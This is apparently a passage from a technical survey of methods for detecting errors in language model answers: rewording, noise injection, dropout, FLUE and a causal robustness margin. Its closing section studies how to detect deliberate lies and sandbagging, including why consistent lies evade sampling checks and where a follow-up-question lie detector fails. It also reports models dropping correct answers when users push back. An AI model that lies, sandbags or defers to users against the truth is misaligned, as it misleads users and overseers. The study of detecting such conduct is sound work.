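A program can also leave the question unchanged and alter the text before or after it. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) supply the first words of the answer, such as "I am not sure but it could be", have the model complete the sentence, and compare the result with its ordinary answer. This takes one extra answer, while SPUQ takes about five.

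They tested about 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions on text-davinci-003, a very old GPT-3 model, and people labelled the answers. On HotpotQA, 88% of the right answers stayed the same after the uncertain opening, compared with 45% of the wrong ones. If every changed answer is flagged as wrong, those rates give an AUROC of 0.71.

The method doesn't seem to depend on the doubt in the wording. With the confident opening "It must be", 83% of right answers and 33% of wrong ones stayed the same, for an AUROC of 0.75. On Natural Questions, both openings gave an AUROC of 0.74. The confident opening also led the model to write that "it must be impossible to answer this question" in some cases where it had previously made up an answer.

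Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a neutral sentence on the same topic before the question. For example, they add "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. Their score, Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3, is

$$C3 = 1 - \tilde D\left(P, P^{\mathcal{E}}\right),$$

where $P$ is the distribution of answers to the original prompt, $P^{\mathcal{E}}$ is the distribution over all the added contexts, and $\tilde D$ is a distance between 0 and 1. By this definition, C3 measures only a shift between the two conditions. A model that splits evenly between G12C and G12D with and without the added sentence has a distance of 0 and therefore counts as fully consistent. In practice, chance differences between two small samples will lower its score a little. C3 is best read alongside ordinary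 self-consistency, which would flag such a model at once.

Wu and colleagues collected 30 answers with added context and 30 without for each question. The table gives the AUROC averaged over 16 models.

| Benchmark | Self-consistency | Paraphrasing | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
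| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

On all six benchmarks, C3 beat self-consistency and self-consistency beat paraphrasing. Together with the results from Tong and colleagues, paraphrasing's poor performance here is a good reason to doubt that it improves detection by default. On SimpleQA, calibration error fell from 0.39 with self-consistency to 0.17 with C3. C3 takes a lot of compute because it needs 60 answers per question, but small models wrote the added sentences nearly as well as GPT-4.1. Within the Llama and Mistral families, C3 generally worked better on larger models.

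### Challenging the answer

A user who doubts an answer may ask "Are you sure?" Unlike a request for a confidence score, this question prompts the model to answer again, so a program can check whether the answer changes. But the question also suggests that the user thinks the answer is wrong, and models that have learned to defer to users may abandon correct answers for that reason alone.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. They followed each answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate conversation, with "You are wrong!"

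| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost: "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost: "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers corrected: "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers corrected: "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 93 | 10 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 14 | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 30 | 6 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 14 | 12 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 changed 54% of its right answers when asked whether it was sure, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 71% when told that it was wrong. A detector that treated every change as a sign of error would wrongly flag all of these answers. Even if every wrong answer had also changed, the detector's AUROC in these tests would be at most 0.73 for GPT-5.2 and 0.65 for Claude.

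Gemini 3 Pro rarely abandoned a right answer when challenged, so a changed answer from that model may be a sign that the first one was wrong. But the counts don't show how often a wrong answer changed to a different wrong answer, which a detector would also flag. Saadat and Nemzer also didn't repeat the questions without a challenge, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between samples. The models differ in which challenge affects them more, so a user would have to test each new model on questions with known answers before relying on either challenge.

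### Paraphrases that change the question

Rewording is a fair test only if the right answer stays the same, and paraphrases don't always preserve it. In the Jay-Z example, the original question asked whether something will happen, but one of the four paraphrases began "Is it likely that" and another "Is it possible that", which changed the meaning. The right answer to all three was "Yes", but for a less certain event the answers could differ.

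Even if only one paraphrase in ten changes the question's meaning, 41% of sets of five will contain at least one that does. A model that answers all five correctly will then appear unstable. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results of paraphrasing in their tests to these changes in meaning, but their comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Paraphrases that keep the meaning but are harder to understand could have the same effect.

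The usual safeguard is a similarity filter. Tong and colleagues keep a paraphrase only if the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the original is between 0.6 and 0.95. The lower limit removes questions that differ too much from the original, and the upper limit removes near-copies that would add nothing. SPUQ's weights serve a similar purpose without rejecting anything. Neither approach is safe on its own, because a small edit can reverse a question's meaning while keeping most of its words. For example, "Which drug replaced sotorasib?" would probably pass the filter as a paraphrase of "Which drug did sotorasib replace?"

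A stricter check can begin with a program that rejects any paraphrase in which a name, number, date or negation has changed. A judge model can then compare the two questions and look for an answer that would be right for one and wrong for the other. It should not see the tested model's answers, which might influence its decision. People should read a sample of the paraphrases that pass, especially for technical questions, where terms that look like synonyms may have different meanings.

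Paraphrases can also be tested on questions with known answers. If a model reliably answers the originals but does clearly worse on the paraphrases, the paraphrases are probably faulty. Wu and colleagues similarly checked whether their added sentences systematically shifted accuracy. This test can reveal a bad paraphrase generator, but it can't show whether a particular paraphrase of a new question is sound.

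### Errors that survive every wording

Some errors persist through every paraphrase, as Kim and colleagues found, and a wrong answer that never changes gives rewording methods nothing to detect.

Song and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of rewording that also helps to explain this limit. In it, the right answer is a number $f^*(x)$ that depends on the input, and the model's answer is $\hat f(x)$. The program makes small random changes of size $\sigma$ to the input $x_0$, but only in directions that leave the right answer unchanged. The variance of the model's answers is then

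$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat f(x')] \approx \sigma^2\,\|\nabla \hat f(x_0)\|^2 \sin^2\theta,$$

where $x'$ is the changed input, $\nabla \hat f$ is the gradient (the direction and rate of steepest increase) of the model's answer, and $\theta$ is the angle between that gradient and the gradient of the right answer. A large variance means that the model responds to features of the input that shouldn't matter. But a model whose answer is always 5 too high has exactly the right gradient, so $\theta$ is zero and the variance vanishes. Rewording can show that a model is sensitive to the wrong things, but not that its answer is correct.

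Wu and colleagues found many such errors. For each question, they averaged accuracy and C3 over the 16 models, then looked for questions with below-median accuracy but above-median consistency. High School Statistics had a marked cluster of these questions, and C3 also had its lowest AUROC on that benchmark. The researchers suggest that the models share misconceptions about particular statistical concepts.

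### SHINE: when stability is the warning sign

SHINE, from *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within* (Lee, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), can detect some of these repeated errors by blurring the subject of the question, which a paraphrase leaves intact. A well-founded answer should stay the same when the question is paraphrased but change when its subject is blurred. If the answer stays the same even then, it probably doesn't rest on knowledge of the subject.

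The method adds noise to the embeddings of the named entities, which are the lists of numbers that represent those tokens before the first layer. This requires white-box access. The program keeps the wording of the answer fixed and recalculates the probability of every possible token at each place. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{\hat p(v)},$$

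where $p$ and $\hat p$ are the probabilities before and after the noise. If only two tokens are possible and the first falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the divergence is 0.79. If it falls only to 0.85, the divergence is 0.01.

In a first experiment on 36 responses from Llama 2 13B, the average divergence was 0.92 for correct answers and 0.21 for answers about things that don't exist. It was highest, at 1.36, when the model had learned about the subject but its answer contradicted what it had learned. SHINE therefore uses two tests. The first applies the noise ten times and labels the text as fabricated if the divergence is low. The second checks whether the noise makes the tokens of the answer more or less likely. Tokens based on what the model learned about the subject should become less likely, while tokens that contradict it may become more likely. SHINE sends unclear cases to SelfCheckGPT.

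One TriviaQA question asked which tennis player is the daughter of Melanie Molitor. Llama 2 answered "Serena Williams" in all ten samples, although the right answer is Martina Hingis. SHINE labelled this answer as fabricated because its divergence was 0.04, far below the threshold of about 1. The seven other methods that Lee and colleagues tested all accepted it.

On a set of questions about real and invented things, SHINE flagged 91% of Llama 2's fabricated answers, compared with 18% for SelfCheckGPT and 65% for semantic entropy. But it also flagged 27% of the correct answers, about twice as many as SelfCheckGPT. Its overall advantage was much smaller on newer models. With Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, its average accuracy on the same kind of question was less than one percentage point higher than BSDetector's, which needs no access to the model's internals. On TriviaQA, SHINE also led the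 best rival method by less than one point for all four models tested.

SHINE needs no training but does need labelled examples to set its thresholds. Lee and colleagues limit it to questions about named entities, so it doesn't cover arithmetic or reasoning. They also couldn't test Qwen2.5 7B on questions about invented things, because it declined to answer so many that few fabricated answers remained.

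## Disturbing the internal computation to find mistakes

SHINE adds noise before the first layer and treats an unchanged answer as a warning sign. Other methods use the same white-box access to disturb the layers themselves, but they usually treat an answer that changes under a small disturbance as more likely to be wrong.

### Dropout as a substitute for many models

Training data don't fully determine a model's weights, because many other sets of weights would fit the data about as well. Each set gives a plausible model. If nearly all of these models gave G12C as the target of sotorasib, the data would probably support that answer. If they disagreed, the answer from the one model that was trained would be unreliable. Training a large model dozens of times to check is too expensive, so researchers look for cheaper ways to compare plausible models.

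Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, found one in dropout, a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's activations to zero at every step. Developers normally switch dropout off when training ends. Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran the same input through the network $T$ times and averaged the results:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \omega_t),$$

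where $\omega_t$ stands for the weights that remain active in run $t$. Each run acts as a different plausible model, so disagreement between runs estimates epistemic uncertainty.

A single run can't show whether an answer is reliable, because a network may assign a probability near 1 to its answer even when the input is unlike anything in its training data. Gal and Ghahramani trained small networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and tested them far beyond the measured dates. With dropout off, the network predicted an absurd value with no sign of uncertainty. Turning dropout on didn't make the prediction sensible, but the results varied enough between runs to show that it was unreliable.

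The theory applies to networks trained with dropout, but many language models, including the Llama family, have no dropout layers. When Liu and colleagues zeroed 1% of the outputs in some upper layers, accuracy on CSQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 70.1% to 67.5%. They suspect that zeroing removes information that later layers need.

Dropout is still useful in smaller models that were built with it. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to DeBERTa, a small language model trained for the study to recognise hallucinations. Running this detector 20 times with dropout on raised its accuracy from 91.3% to 93.2%. Because dropout disturbs only the detector, the method needs no access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer.

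### FLUE: imitating dropout in a single run

Running a large model many times takes a lot of compute, so *FLUE* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2025) is designed to get the effect of dropout from one run. It relies on neighbouring upper layers often having similar hidden states.

1. The program chooses a block of consecutive layers whose hidden states are similar, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75.
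2. At each place in the answer, it converts the hidden state of every layer in the block into scores for all possible tokens.
3. It mixes these scores with random weights that add up to 1, and repeats the mixing, for example ten times. This takes little computation because the model itself runs only once.
4. It measures the uncertainty of each token from the spread of the mixes.
5. A small additional network turns the sequence of token uncertainties into one score for the answer.

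If all the layers in the block favour G12C, every mix will favour it too. If some favour G12D, the result will depend on the random weights.

The formal argument that these mixes match dropout holds in a limit where the layers become identical and the random weights equal. In that limit, all the mixes are the same and can't reveal any uncertainty, so the case for FLUE depends on its test results.

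Averaged over eight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, FLUE's AUROC was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than that of semantic entropy on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, but 0.10 lower on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, and 0.06 lower on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. On a sample of SQuAD questions with Llama 2 7B, FLUE took 15 minutes, while semantic entropy with ten answers took 76 minutes.

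FLUE also did poorly on one model, which the averages don't show. Its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.87 on Llama 3 8B but only 0.58 to 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, where semantic entropy had 0.75 to 0.89. Because FLUE's performance dropped so much between two closely related models, users should test it again whenever they change models.

### Adding noise while sampling

The method from Liu and colleagues adds small random numbers, or noise, to activations instead of setting any of them to zero. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The method adds noise to the feed-forward activations, by default in roughly the top third of the layers (layers 20 to 32 in a 32-layer Llama 2 model).

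1. The program draws a list of random numbers between 0 and a maximum $\alpha$, one for each number in the activations.
2. While the model writes an answer, the program adds this same list at every selected layer and every token.
3. It draws the tokens at a temperature of 0.5, as in ordinary sampling.
4. It draws a new list for the next answer and continues until it has ten answers.
5. It calculates the entropy of the ten answers and flags the question if the entropy exceeds a threshold.

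Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations has about the same effect as changing some of the model's weights. So each answer in effect comes from a slightly different model, and the ten answers vary both because the models differ and because sampling is random.

Reusing the list across layers matters because each layer adds its result to a running total, where independent noise would partly cancel out. For Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.77 without noise, 0.80 with independent noise and 0.83 with shared noise.

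The method needs no extra samples because it changes how the model generates the ten answers that ordinary sampling already requires. A graphics processor can generate all ten at once, each with its own noise, and Liu and colleagues noticed no additional delay.

### Detection with and without noise

Liu and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC without noise, then with noise.

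| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

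The best-known result is a rise in the detection score for Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, from 71.56 to 76.14 out of 100. The final paper and the slides Liu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 give the same figures. With ten samples and a maximum noise of 0.07, the error margins were about half a point, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the model solved only about 24% of these problems, so the result is a poor guide to models that solve most of them.

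The average gain was 0.046 on GSM8K, 0.020 on CSQA and 0.011 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that noise helps more when the model reasons in several steps, because the effects of the noise accumulate from step to step. TriviaQA answers are short, so these effects have less chance to accumulate.

Detection on GSM8K stopped improving between temperatures of 0.8 and 1, but adding noise at 0.8 still improved it. This suggests that noise does more than make the answers more random, as a higher temperature would, possibly because temperature affects only the last step of the computation. If a model gives G12D a probability of 0.99 because of a fragile step in an earlier layer, sampling will rarely produce another answer, but noise may disrupt that earlier step.

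On TriviaQA, the choice of uncertainty score mattered more than adding noise. For Llama 2 7B, noise raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.757 to 0.772. Predictive entropy, which uses the token probabilities of the sampled answers and adjusts for length, reached 0.793 without noise, higher than any of the other four scores reached with noise. A user who has token probabilities should therefore try a better score before adding noise.

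Liu and colleagues also compared noise with shuffling the solved examples in the prompt. For Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, shuffling lowered the AUROC from 0.765 to 0.761, while noise raised it to 0.827 and using both raised it to 0.828. On TriviaQA, shuffling raised the AUROC to 0.783, noise to 0.785 and both together to 0.792. Noise and shuffling seem to reveal partly different errors on factual questions, so combining them may be worthwhile there.

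### Choosing how much noise to add

Adding noise improves detection only at intermediate strengths, where it changes more wrong answers than right ones. Noise that is too weak leaves both right and wrong answers the same, and noise that is too strong corrupts both.

Liu and colleagues tried six maximum values from 0.01 to 0.11 and chose the one that performed best on separate questions with known answers. For Mistral 7B, this was 0.03 on GSM8K, 0.07 on CSQA and 0.01 on TriviaQA. So although the method needs no training, it does need labelled questions, preferably from the task the detector will be used on.

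A simpler rule scales the noise to the size of the activations, so one setting can serve several tasks. With noise of up to 0.3 times the activation size, Llama 3.2 3B kept most of its small gain on TriviaQA. On GSM8K, however, its AUROC was 0.799, compared with 0.827 with noise tuned to that task, so it lost almost half the gain.

The right amount of noise also depends on the layer, because an early disturbance passes through more layers and can grow. In a test on CSQA, the best maximum for the noise was 0.05 in the upper layers and 0.01 in the middle or lower layers, and Liu and colleagues used 0.005 for noise in all layers at once. After this adjustment, the choice of layers made little difference, and the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.71, compared with 0.68 without noise. Noise centred on zero worked nearly as well as positive noise.

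Noise shouldn't make the answers much worse, and accuracy in most of these tests stayed the same or rose slightly. A large rise would be a reason to suspect sandbagging, which requires a different kind of test.

### The causal robustness margin

Adding random noise tests whether an answer changes under a disturbance of a given size. In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) instead look for the smallest disturbance that changes the answer. They call this the causal robustness margin and expect it to be smaller for wrong answers.

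They choose the direction in which to push the activations with the Jacobian lens, rather than at random. Gurnee and colleagues introduced this tool in 2026 to connect a hidden state in any layer with the words that the model is likely to write. For each layer $\ell$, the tool has a matrix $J_\ell$ that records how a small change in that layer's hidden state affects the final hidden state, on average over thousands of prompts. Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's output step gives a probability for every token. These probabilities show which word the layer is pushing the model towards before the model has written anything.

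The procedure has four steps.

1. The model answers the question without any disturbance.
2. At the last token of the prompt, the program applies the lens to each of the last ten layers and notes the most probable token. The token that comes up in the most layers is the consensus token.
3. For each of the ten layers, the program uses the lens to find the direction $v_\ell$ that corresponds to the consensus token. It then changes the hidden state $h_\ell$ to

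$$h_\ell + \alpha\,\frac{\|h_\ell\|}{\|v_\ell\|}\,v_\ell .$$

4. It starts with $\alpha$ at 0.01 and −0.01 and increases the size in steps of 0.01 up to 0.50. It stops at the first answer that differs in meaning from the original. The size of $\alpha$ at that point is the margin.

The fraction in the formula makes $\alpha$ comparable between layers, so an $\alpha$ of 0.04 means a push 4% as long as the hidden state. The push strengthens the consensus token when $\alpha$ is positive and weakens it when $\alpha$ is negative. Suppose the model's answer, G12D, is also the consensus token. If the answer stays the same under every push of size up to 0.03 but changes to G12C at −0.04, the margin is 0.04.

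A positive push may also turn a wrong answer into the right one. In many of the wrong answers that Komanduri and colleagues examined, the consensus token matched the right answer although the model wrote something else. Among the wrong answers of Llama 3.1 8B, 25% became right at the margin on TriviaQA and 52% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Because MedQA questions have so few options, some switches will be correct by chance. Steering alone is not a way to correct answers, because the wrong ones have to be identified first.

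The procedure tests only one direction per question, so a smaller push in another direction might also change the answer. The measured margin is therefore an upper limit on the smallest push that would change the answer, and an answer that looks robust may still be fragile. A related method in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) measures how far the final hidden state can move before the next-token probabilities change too much. It examines only the last step in predicting one token, whereas the causal robustness margin measures how disturbing ten layers affects the answer's meaning.

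### How well the margin finds errors

Komanduri and colleagues tested three models on five question sets: TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, MedQA, PopQA (which has many questions about obscure subjects) and SciQ (science questions). The table gives the AUROC of the margin alone.

| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.573 |
| TriviaQA | 0.743 | 0.751 | 0.711 |
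| MedQA | 0.706 | 0.624 | 0.558 |
| PopQA | 0.670 | 0.736 | 0.697 |
| SciQ | 0.693 | 0.666 | 0.654 |

Right answers had a larger average margin than wrong ones in all 15 tests. For Llama on TriviaQA, the average was 0.151 for right answers and 0.047 for wrong ones. But an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.75 is unimpressive for a method that may take up to 100 extra runs per question, and scores that need fewer runs often did better. The next table compares them for Llama. Self-consistency uses ten answers at a temperature of 0.7, and token entropy uses one.

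| Question set | Margin | Token entropy | Token entropy and margin | Self-consistency | Self-consistency and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.579 | 0.538 | 0.576 | 0.524 | 0.569 |
| TriviaQA | 0.743 | 0.834 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| MedQA | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.736 | 0.665 | 0.721 |
| PopQA | 0.670 | 0.817 | 0.815 | 0.821 | 0.832 |
| SciQ | 0.693 | 0.677 | 0.725 | 0.717 | 0.747 |

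Across all three models, token entropy beat the margin in 11 of the 15 tests. Three of the four exceptions were on TruthfulQA, where both scores were close to chance.

The margin is more useful when added to self-consistency, which it improved in every test. The largest gain on TriviaQA was for Gemma, whose AUROC rose from 0.653 to 0.752. Gemma tends to repeat its answers, so self-consistency has little disagreement to measure and a second source of information helps. However, Gemma's token entropy alone reached 0.783 on the same questions, and it also beat the combination of self-consistency and margin on MedQA, PopQA and SciQ. The gain therefore matters mainly in the unlikely case that someone can alter a model's activations but doesn't use its token probabilities.

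Adding the margin to token entropy, the more relevant test, improved detection in 11 of the 15 cases, by up to 0.067, but worsened it for all three models on MedQA. Adding the margin to the average of the highest token probability at each step also worsened detection on MedQA, from 0.755 to 0.730 for Llama. Komanduri and colleagues combined the scores with logistic regression, fitting a weight for each score on some of the questions and applying the weights to the others. This method fits the probability of an error rather than the ranking of the answers, so adding a score with some useful information can still make the ranking worse.

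The step size may partly explain the margin's limited success. Gemma's average margin was only 0.012 on a group of PopQA questions that it nearly always got wrong. Since 0.01 is the smallest value the program can record, at least 80% of these answers must have changed at the first step. The program can't rank answers that share the same margin. Smaller steps might separate them, but the sweep would take even longer.

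### Whether the margin reflects knowledge

An answer might withstand a perturbation for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. To check this, Komanduri and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia facts about the subjects of some PopQA questions, and left out the subjects of other questions as a control. Accuracy on the first group rose from 11% to 55% for Llama, 4% to 33% for Qwen and 6% to 43% for Gemma. Accuracy on the control group hardly changed.

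The margins of newly correct answers rose too, from 0.040 to 0.072 for Llama, from 0.029 to 0.063 for Qwen and from 0.011 to 0.020 for Gemma. This supports the idea that learning a fact makes the answer more stable. But Qwen's average margin rose almost as much for the control subjects, which were left out of the training data (0.016), as for the subjects included in it (0.018), so most of its overall rise may be a general effect of fine-tuning. The Llama and Gemma results are more convincing because both models had slightly lower margins in the control group.

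Fine-tuning on a subject also raised Qwen's average margin from 0.030 to 0.040 on questions it got wrong both before and after training. A user who keeps the old threshold after fine-tuning may therefore accept more wrong answers.

### Firmly held misconceptions

Disturbing the computation can reveal some consistent errors, because an answer may be the same in every ordinary sample and still change under a small disturbance. It can't reveal an error that the model has learned as thoroughly as a correct answer. This limit is visible on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, where the margin has an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.58.

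Wrong answers on TruthfulQA had average margins of 0.112 to 0.137. For Qwen and Gemma, these were higher than the averages for right answers on TriviaQA (0.086 and 0.096), so a threshold chosen on TriviaQA would accept many of the misconceptions.

Part of this difference may come from how changes in the answers were detected. On TriviaQA, the program compared short answers by matching their text, but on TruthfulQA a judge model decided whether the meaning had changed. The judge may count two answers as different only after a larger change. Either way, margins from different kinds of question aren't on the same scale.

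### Moving to another model

Each of these methods has settings that depend on the model. FLUE needs a block of similar layers, noise injection needs a suitable maximum noise level, and the causal robustness margin needs lens matrices for every layer it disturbs. Komanduri and colleagues used existing matrices for their three models, and they warn that the best direction, layers and scaling could differ for other models. The largest model in these tests had 70 billion parameters, and most models had 13 billion or fewer, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

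All three methods also need white-box access. FLUE can use an open model as a stand-in for a closed one, but this makes it much less accurate. When Llama 2 7B was treated as a closed model, FLUE's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.69, compared with 0.89 when it could use the model's hidden states directly. Across five models and five question sets, AUROC with a stand-in ranged from 0.58 to 0.77, which was better in most cases than asking those models for their confidence.

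### Disturbing activations or just reading them

A probe only has to read the activations, so disturbing them is worth the extra work only if it adds information that the probe would miss. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests this by comparing a classifier that uses hidden states from undisturbed runs with one that also uses the changes in those states after keywords are disturbed. The added information raised the AUROC by 0.016 for Llama, 0.018 for Mistral and 0.091 for Qwen. According to the paper, the benefit was clearest when the classifier was applied to new subject areas, where the undisturbed hidden states became much less informative.

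Noise can also help train a probe. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) adds random noise to hidden states while preserving the input's underlying meaning, so that the probe learns to recognise unstable states. The paper reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common errors are and isn't comparable with AUROC. For Llama 2 7B, the area rose from 76.0 with an ordinary probe to 83.1 with this one on TriviaQA, but only from 33.6 to 33.8 on MMLU.

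## Disturbing the model to find deliberate misbehaviour

Small disturbances expose mistakes by changing the model's answers, but a lie may stay the same. Methods for detecting lies and sandbagging therefore look for other effects, such as an unusual pattern across the model's layers or a rise in its test score.

### Why agreement says little about a lie

Suppose a model is instructed to promote a drug that targets G12D, and it falsely answers that sotorasib targets G12D too. Because the instructions favour that particular falsehood, ten samples will probably all contain it, and semantic entropy will miss it as it misses other consistent errors. If the model is instead told only to lie, any wrong protein will do, so the samples may name several, as they would if the model did not know the answer. Agreement between samples depends on how many falsehoods would fit the instructions, so neither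 high nor low agreement shows that the model is lying.

Asking the model to confirm its answer doesn't help much either. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *How to Catch an AI Liar* that GPT-3.5 maintained its lies in more than 80% of cases when they asked follow-up questions, although they hadn't told it to.

Sandbagging can also look like ignorance, because the model's answers may vary from sample to sample. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a test in which Llama 3 8B was told to underperform on questions with ten options. On average, the most common answer made up only 47% of each question's five samples.

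A judge model can catch a lie like any other wrong answer if it has the right one. But it can't show that the falsehood was deliberate, and Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a second model may miss a lie about information that only the lying model has.

### Unrelated follow-up questions

Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector on the hypothesis that a model will answer later questions differently if it has just lied. They count a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. This definition is looser than Ren and colleagues' because it doesn't require intent. The conference version (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2024) also requires the model to have an incentive to make the false statement.

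The method is output-based, since the questions come after the suspect answer.

1. The program adds one of 48 fixed yes-or-no questions after the suspect answer and records the model's likelier reply.
2. It resets the conversation to the suspect answer and asks the next question, until it has all 48 replies.
3. A classifier turns the replies into a probability that the answer was a lie.

Half of the questions concern lying, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?" Ten ask about simple facts, and 14 have no clear answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. The classifier is a logistic regression, which has the form

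$$P(\text{lie}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + \sum_{j=1}^{48} w_j a_j,$$

where $a_j$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Training sets the constant $b$ and the weights $w_j$. If the replies give a $z$ of 2, the probability is 0.88.

One of the researchers explained in the post *I don't find the lie detection results that surprising* that the signal arises because models that have just lied are more likely to claim that lying is morally acceptable and to lie again. On one dataset, lying models answered "yes" 73% of the time when asked whether their previous statement was accurate, compared with 95% for honest models. Treating a "no" to this one question as a sign of lying would give an AUROC of only 0.61, so the detector needs many such questions.

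The researchers trained the detector on answers from GPT-3.5, half of which were lies the model had been instructed to tell, and it separated new lies of the same kind from truthful answers almost perfectly. They then applied it without retraining to lies that arose in other ways. The table gives the AUROC for detectors that use only one type of question, first with plain yes-or-no replies and then with the difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no".

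| Origin of the lies | Questions about lying | Factual questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to lie about one topic only | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.68 → 0.71 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| Role-play with an incentive to lie | 0.71 → 0.85 | 0.53 → 0.64 | 0.62 → 0.81 |
| User suggests a wrong answer | 0.46 → 0.73 | 0.44 → 0.77 | 0.57 → 0.53 |
| Models fine-tuned to lie | 0.88 → 0.87 | 0.89 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.92 |

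With all 48 questions and plain replies, the AUROC was 0.76 on the role-play lies and 0.42 when the model went along with a user's wrong suggestion. Using token probabilities raised the second figure to 0.74. The plain version needs only black-box access, but it is weakest on these cases, which are the more realistic ones.

The score also seems to reflect the model's readiness to lie more than whether the statement in question is true. It correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with how likely the model was to lie in its next replies. The detector raised false alarms when a model had been instructed to lie but hadn't yet lied, and it missed lies when the model was later instructed to be truthful from then on. However, it still gave a low probability of lying when the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones, so it wasn't simply responding to false text.

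A detector trained on instructed lies might learn to recognise the instruction. Pacchiardi and colleagues reduced this risk by also instructing the honest models to answer truthfully. The results on fine-tuned models are better evidence, because those models lied without an instruction in the prompt. The AUROC was at least 0.94 for all four fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, but it ranged from 0.46 to 1.00 for the smallest LLaMA model, depending on the fine-tuning.

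### How LLMScan works

Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2025) expect a model's tokens and layers to contribute differently when the model misbehaves. Their method, LLMScan, disturbs the model itself by removing each token and layer in turn and measuring the effect.

1. The program runs the prompt normally. It records the attention scores, which measure how strongly each token draws on the others, and the logit of the first output token, which is its raw score before conversion to a probability.
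2. It replaces one prompt token with a dash, runs the prompt again and measures how far the attention scores have moved. It repeats this for every prompt token.
3. It restores the prompt and skips one layer, so that the output of the layer before goes straight to the layer after. It measures the change in the first output token's logit, and repeats this for every layer.
4. It summarises the token effects in five statistics: the mean, standard deviation, range, skewness (how lopsided the effects are) and kurtosis (how much they are dominated by extreme values).
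5. A classifier uses these statistics and the layer effects to estimate the probability of misbehaviour.

The two kinds of effect are

$$E_i = \|A - A'_i\| \qquad \text{and} \qquad E_\ell = z_0 - z_0^{-\ell},$$

where $A$ holds the normal attention scores and $A'_i$ the scores after the program has replaced token $i$. The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. $z_0$ is the normal logit of the first output token and $z_0^{-\ell}$ is its logit without layer $\ell$. If the logit is 20 normally and 14 without layer 5, the effect of layer 5 is 6.

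The five statistics are necessary because prompts differ in length and the classifier needs a fixed number of inputs. The layer effects need no summary because a given model always has the same number of layers. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. To reduce computation, the program uses attention scores from only nine heads, three from each of three layers.

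The classifier consists of two small neural networks, one for the token statistics and one for the layer effects. The final score is the geometric mean of their two probabilities, so 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6.

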